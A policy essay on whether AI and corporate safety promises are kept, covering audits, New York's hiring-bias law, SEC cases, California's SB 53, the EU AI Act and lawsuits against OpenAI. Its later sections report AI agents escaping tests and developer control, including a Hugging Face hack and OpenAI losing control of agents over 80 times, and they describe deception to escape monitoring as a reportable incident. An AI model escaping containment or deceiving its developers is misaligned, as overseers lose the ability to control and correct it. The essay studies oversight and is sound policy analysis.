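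Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it doesn't issue compliance reports and that its software collects information and helps customers meet requirements. According to IANS Research, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

These are accusations by an anonymous author writing for a group of dissatisfied people, not findings by a court or regulator. Shared templates alone prove little, because many companies sensibly start from the same model policy. The claim about timing would be easier to settle. An auditor can't honestly conclude in April whether a control worked through June, so dated drafts of the reports would be strong evidence for or against the claim.

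The dispute is about security reports rather than AI certificates, but with both, buyers can read the auditor's conclusion and usually can't see the work behind it. Even if Delve is right that responsibility lies with the auditors, its customers' clients still need to know whether those auditors did any testing.

### Do defects found show that AI audits work?

Supporters of AI audits cite the defects that auditors find and firms then fix. EY, for example, found that 92 per cent of organisations with formal assurance reviews had uncovered problems. An audit that leads an employer to repair a biased scoring model does some good, regardless of who paid for it.

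Critics reply that auditors depend on their clients for work, and that the field has few agreed measures. Two auditors could test the same hiring tool with different definitions of fairness and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. New York City's bias audits partly avoid this problem because the city specifies what auditors must calculate, but most AI audits have no such rule.

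Both sides can be right, because the number of faults an auditor finds doesn't show how many it missed. Firms could estimate that number by having two teams test the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25 different faults, so they missed about five. They probably missed more than that, because both teams are likely to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones.

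Another approach is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012). In hiring, the errors planted to test the employer's reviewer could also test the auditor.

### Access, independence and repeat checks

An auditor needs access to the system the firm actually uses, its logs and the staff who run it. The auditor should also choose what to examine. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits, so they could have run their pollution equipment only when somebody was measuring. An employer could similarly give its reviewer five minutes per file only during audit week. Records from ordinary weeks, picked by the auditor, would show how long reviews usually take and how often the reviewer overrules the software.

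Someone other than the client should assign the auditor and set the fee, so that the auditor is independent. A regulator could collect a charge from every employer that uses hiring software and pay auditors from the pool, much as in Gujarat. This system would be harder to apply to the most capable AI models. Few organisations can test them properly, so choosing an auditor at random would make little difference, and each auditor would need access to valuable secrets. An outside body could still set the fee and decide what the auditor may publish.

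Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for another team to test, while a factory's smoke is gone by the time a second inspector arrives. Many models give varying answers to the same question, so each team would need to run the tests enough times to average out the differences.

The teams would also need to agree beforehand on what to measure. For the eight-second review, they could have two experienced recruiters check a random sample of 500 files and measure the share of wrongful rejections. A large difference between the teams' results would then be a reason to examine the auditor's work, as a large difference between pollution readings was in Gujarat.

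Even an honest audit may change nothing if bad results have no consequences. Gujarat's regulator could impose serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits for the study had their utilities cut off at least once. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if truthful reports would cost them more than reducing their pollution. The invented employer faces a similar choice. Careful reviews would take months of staff time, and it has little reason to do them if it loses nothing from a bad audit.

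## Does legal enforcement bring practice closer to policy?

A penalty gives a firm a reason to keep its promises only if someone is likely to notice when it breaks them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution law. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under the Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency's scheme for firms that report their own violations. Short and Toffel asked when such promises improved compliance and when they stayed symbolic.

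Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Frequent inspections may reassure a well-meaning manager that rivals can't save money by cheating, whereas a firm that signs up to escape a penalty may have little reason to follow through once the threat passes.

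The study is observational, and regulators may threaten the firms they trust least, which might have broken their promises anyway. The finding on inspections is harder to dismiss, because more frequent inspections should uncover more violations and make closely watched facilities look worse. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement, particularly for the firms with the worst records.

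### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to enforce an AI safeguard. Since July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit of any automated tool the law covers (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten working days before using it.

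The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool recommends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio, keep using the tool and still comply. Publishing a low ratio would, however, give rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim.

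In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested whether employers obeyed the law by having 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required audits and notices. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13 (3.3 per cent).

An employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish, so the 95 per cent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. The compliance rate could be anywhere from 4.6 per cent, if all 391 employers used a covered tool, to 100 per cent, if only the 18 that published audits did. The students had no way to tell where in that range the true rate fell, a result Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

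The uncertainty comes from how the law defines a covered tool. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The hypothetical employer with the eight-second reviews relies on the score alone, so the law should cover it. But according to its manual, a person decides, and an outsider reading its website can't see how long the reviews take.

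An employer with unfavorable audit results also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered by the law. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may have ratios that high, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

Auditors have wide discretion even when their audits are published. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let them decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can also leave out some historical data if they disclose that they did so.

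### What the city's inspectors missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among the same 32 companies, the department found one instance of non-compliance and the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential ones.

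The auditors called these 17 instances "potential" because they also could not always tell whether the law covered a company's tool. Both teams looked at the same firms, however, so the comparison still reflects badly on the department. If all 17 were real violations, the department caught about 6 per cent of them. A researcher who relied on its enforcement record would have concluded that nearly every company complied.

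DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints and concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". Complaints were always likely to be weak evidence, because a candidate who never receives a notice doesn't know that software rejected her. The employers that comply least will therefore attract the fewest complaints.

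Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, but each missing notice counts separately, so an employer that failed to notify 10,000 applicants could owe $5 million at the lower rate. That should persuade an employer to pay for an audit, unless it expects never to be caught. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If the department now begins regular inspections, researchers could repeat the search of the 391 websites to see whether more audits appear.

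### How a voluntary statement becomes binding

Local Law 144 creates a duty whether or not an employer has promised anything. Some other laws apply to statements a company chose to make, and others require a company to write a commitment and then keep it. These laws differ in what an authority has to prove and what evidence it can obtain.

| Law or test | What the authority must show | Evidence it can demand | Possible consequence |
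|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | A false or misleading statement that would matter to an investor, usually with some degree of fault | Records and sworn testimony; an investment adviser's books | Fines, repayment, bans |
| US Justice Department's compliance test | Nothing about the programme itself, since the company must persuade prosecutors that it works | Subpoenaed records, plus what the company offers in the hope of leniency | Affects charges, fines and outside monitoring |
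| California's Unfair Competition Law | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Subpoenaed records, then documents and testimony in court proceedings | Court orders, repayment, up to $2,500 per violation |
| California's SB 53 | A developer broke its own safety framework, made a materially false statement about it, or failed to publish or report | Incident reports and risk summaries; other records by subpoena | Up to $1 million per violation |
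| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | A provider broke a duty intentionally or through negligence, or withheld information or access | Documents, and access to the model itself | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sales |

### False claims to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used ordinary securities law against *AI washing*, in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. In March 2024, it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed to use clients' data and machine learning to choose investments. According to the SEC's order, the firm admitted to examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data in this way, but kept making similar claims until 2023. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

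The SEC had a relatively easy task with the advisers because it can inspect their books without first suspecting fraud and needs to prove only negligence. Most securities fraud claims against other companies require proof that somebody lied deliberately or recklessly.

Presto Automation sold AI software that took orders at drive-through restaurants and said that the software eliminated the need for human order-takers. In January 2025, the SEC found that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. It imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances, and Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

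In these cases, companies claimed abilities their products didn't have. The same law could apply to a safety claim, such as "we test every model before release", if it was false and mattered to investors. But the law offers little help with vague principles. In 2017, a US appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors with an ethics code that its chief executive had broken, calling such codes "inherently aspirational". In 2019, another appeals court dismissed a similar claim against the health insurer Cigna, calling the statements in its code a textbook example of puffery, the legal term for praise too general to be true or false.

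A company can reduce its legal risk by replacing a specific promise with a vague one. For example, an executive who writes "we are committed to responsible testing" gives a plaintiff much less to disprove than one who specifies a test and a date.

### Programmes that work only on paper

The US Justice Department considers more than a company's written policies when it investigates a crime. Its guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, tells prosecutors to ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. A company with a good manual but no staff to apply it should therefore fail the evaluation. The last two questions correspond to several of the six steps between a promise and a safer outcome.

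The department added questions about AI in September 2024. Prosecutors may now ask how a company monitors whether its AI works as intended, what standard of human decision-making it uses to assess the AI, and how quickly it can correct a wrong decision. The invented employer would struggle to answer any of these questions because it has never checked its reviewer's decisions against anyone else's.

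This test is more thorough than most surveys and certificates, but prosecutors apply it only after something has gone wrong, and they rarely publish their assessments in detail. The test probably affects companies mainly through their lawyers, who advise them to keep the records a prosecutor would ask for. That advice could lead companies to improve their controls, or only to produce better evidence that they have them, as Edelman found with employers and civil rights law.

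### California's law on safety frameworks

SB 53 comes closest to making a developer's voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state only has to compare the framework with what the developer did, and doesn't have to prove that the developer caused any harm.

However, each developer writes the standard it is held to. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore comply more easily by promising less.

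The wording of OpenAI's safety framework has already caused a dispute. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for systems with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous, but read it as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of also failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither accusation is a finding by the state.

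The authorities also have to learn what happens inside the company. SB 53 gives them two regular sources:

- Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.
- Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, they do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

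The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of incident reporting, and it seems to have fallen outside the rules. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

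Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. In August, a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of OpenAI's role because OpenAI disclosed it.

The state often needs a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous an incident was, but under these conditions the developer has to report only if the answers are already known. Arnold and Llerena note that even then, the law requires little more than a date and a short summary. They recommend covering unexpected events and security failures, and giving agencies the power to ask for more information.

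*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment policy report, describes California's SB 53 as a first step. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on government to verify their claims. The report says that California still needs to improve independent testing and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same definition of a reportable incident, so they have the same gap in incident reporting.

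OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change may be partly about reputation. It also makes commercial sense for a company that expects to tighten its own testing, because a stricter law would impose similar costs on competitors.

### European powers to inspect

The European Commission can demand much more than California's emergency office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can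 also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market.

Under European law, a provider can be fined solely for refusing access or supplying misleading information. Otherwise, a company would gain the most from hiding its records when they are most damaging. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue is also larger, at $300 million compared with $1 million per violation of SB 53.

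The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

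A regulator may first have to establish that the EU's AI Act applies. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers tests of unreleased models with their safeguards switched off. If they are right, the Act would miss an accident during such a test, as California's reporting rules would.

### California's case against OpenAI

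California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, which are activities that unreasonably endanger the public. The complaint's title cites these older laws, not SB 53, and no fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to comply with its own internal policies, and continued testing despite evidence that its security could not contain its models. To win the deception claim, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it could succeed even if every public statement was accurate.

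Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations, since one misleading web page might count as a single violation or as one for each person who relied on it.

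OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. OpenAI's complaint about fairness has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have confirmed similar accidents. But its reply doesn't address the allegation that its own statements were misleading, which depends on what OpenAI said and did.

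The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. The complaint says that OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also says OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to share information.

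If the case proceeds, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce documents and can question employees under oath. It could obtain dated internal records that outside researchers almost never see, such as the messages staff exchanged after the June alert. A settlement might keep those records private.

The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. At least eight states have sued over harm to users. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

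Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they themselves lost money or property.

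### Do firms promise less when promises are enforceable?

A common objection to this kind of liability is that it punishes firms for making promises. A company that publishes a detailed framework can be sued for breaking it, while a competitor that publishes only broad values may be safe. Lawyers for the first company might sensibly advise it to delete the details. Companies would then avoid the ambitious talk that Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen think can improve them.

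The current lawsuits give some support to this concern, since a cautious executive could conclude from them that being frank mainly helps those suing the company. The advocacy groups' complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive on the chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and a warning in the company's stock market filing about the scale of harm a catastrophe could cause. California's complaint relies partly on reports that OpenAI published voluntarily.

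Research on financial disclosure suggests that legal liability can lead companies to disclose either less or more. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, examined companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures and found that they provided less information afterwards. Houston, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared companies before and after legal changes that made lawsuits more or less likely, and found that a greater risk of being sued led companies to volunteer more forecasts, especially of bad news. A company that expects a lawsuit can protect itself by admitting a problem early, but one that has just been sued over its statements may prefer to make fewer of them.

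Evidence from AI companies is thinner. The Future of Life Institute has warned that many leading developers are quietly walking back their safety commitments, KQED reports. That would support the objection, but the timing fits it poorly. Google and OpenAI added clauses about their competitors' conduct in early 2025, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard that May, before SB 53 became law in September, though the companies may have expected legislation. In February 2026, shortly after the law took effect, Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but it cited competition as the reason and also committed to regular risk reports.

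California's SB 53 defines which companies it covers, by revenue and computing power, but lets them decide how much to promise. A large developer can't respond by having no framework, but it can write a vaguer one. New York's law, by contrast, specifies what an auditor must calculate but leaves employers to judge whether they need an audit. A law that specified both who is covered and what they must do would leave less room for either kind of avoidance, but it would also lock in tests that may soon be out of date.

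Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if developers have to report only what their risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, developers have a reason to do them less thoroughly or skip them. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies report some findings anonymously or in aggregate. Regulators could also reduce penalties for violations that companies report themselves, as the Environmental Protection Agency does.

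Researchers could test whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Developers must publish each material change, so successive versions should be available. Two people who don't know the versions' dates could independently count the specific commitments in each, such as a named test, a deadline or a condition for stopping. They could then compare developers that the law covers with smaller ones that publish frameworks voluntarily. If the covered developers removed more of these commitments after January 2026 than the smaller ones did, that would be better evidence for the objection than any now available.
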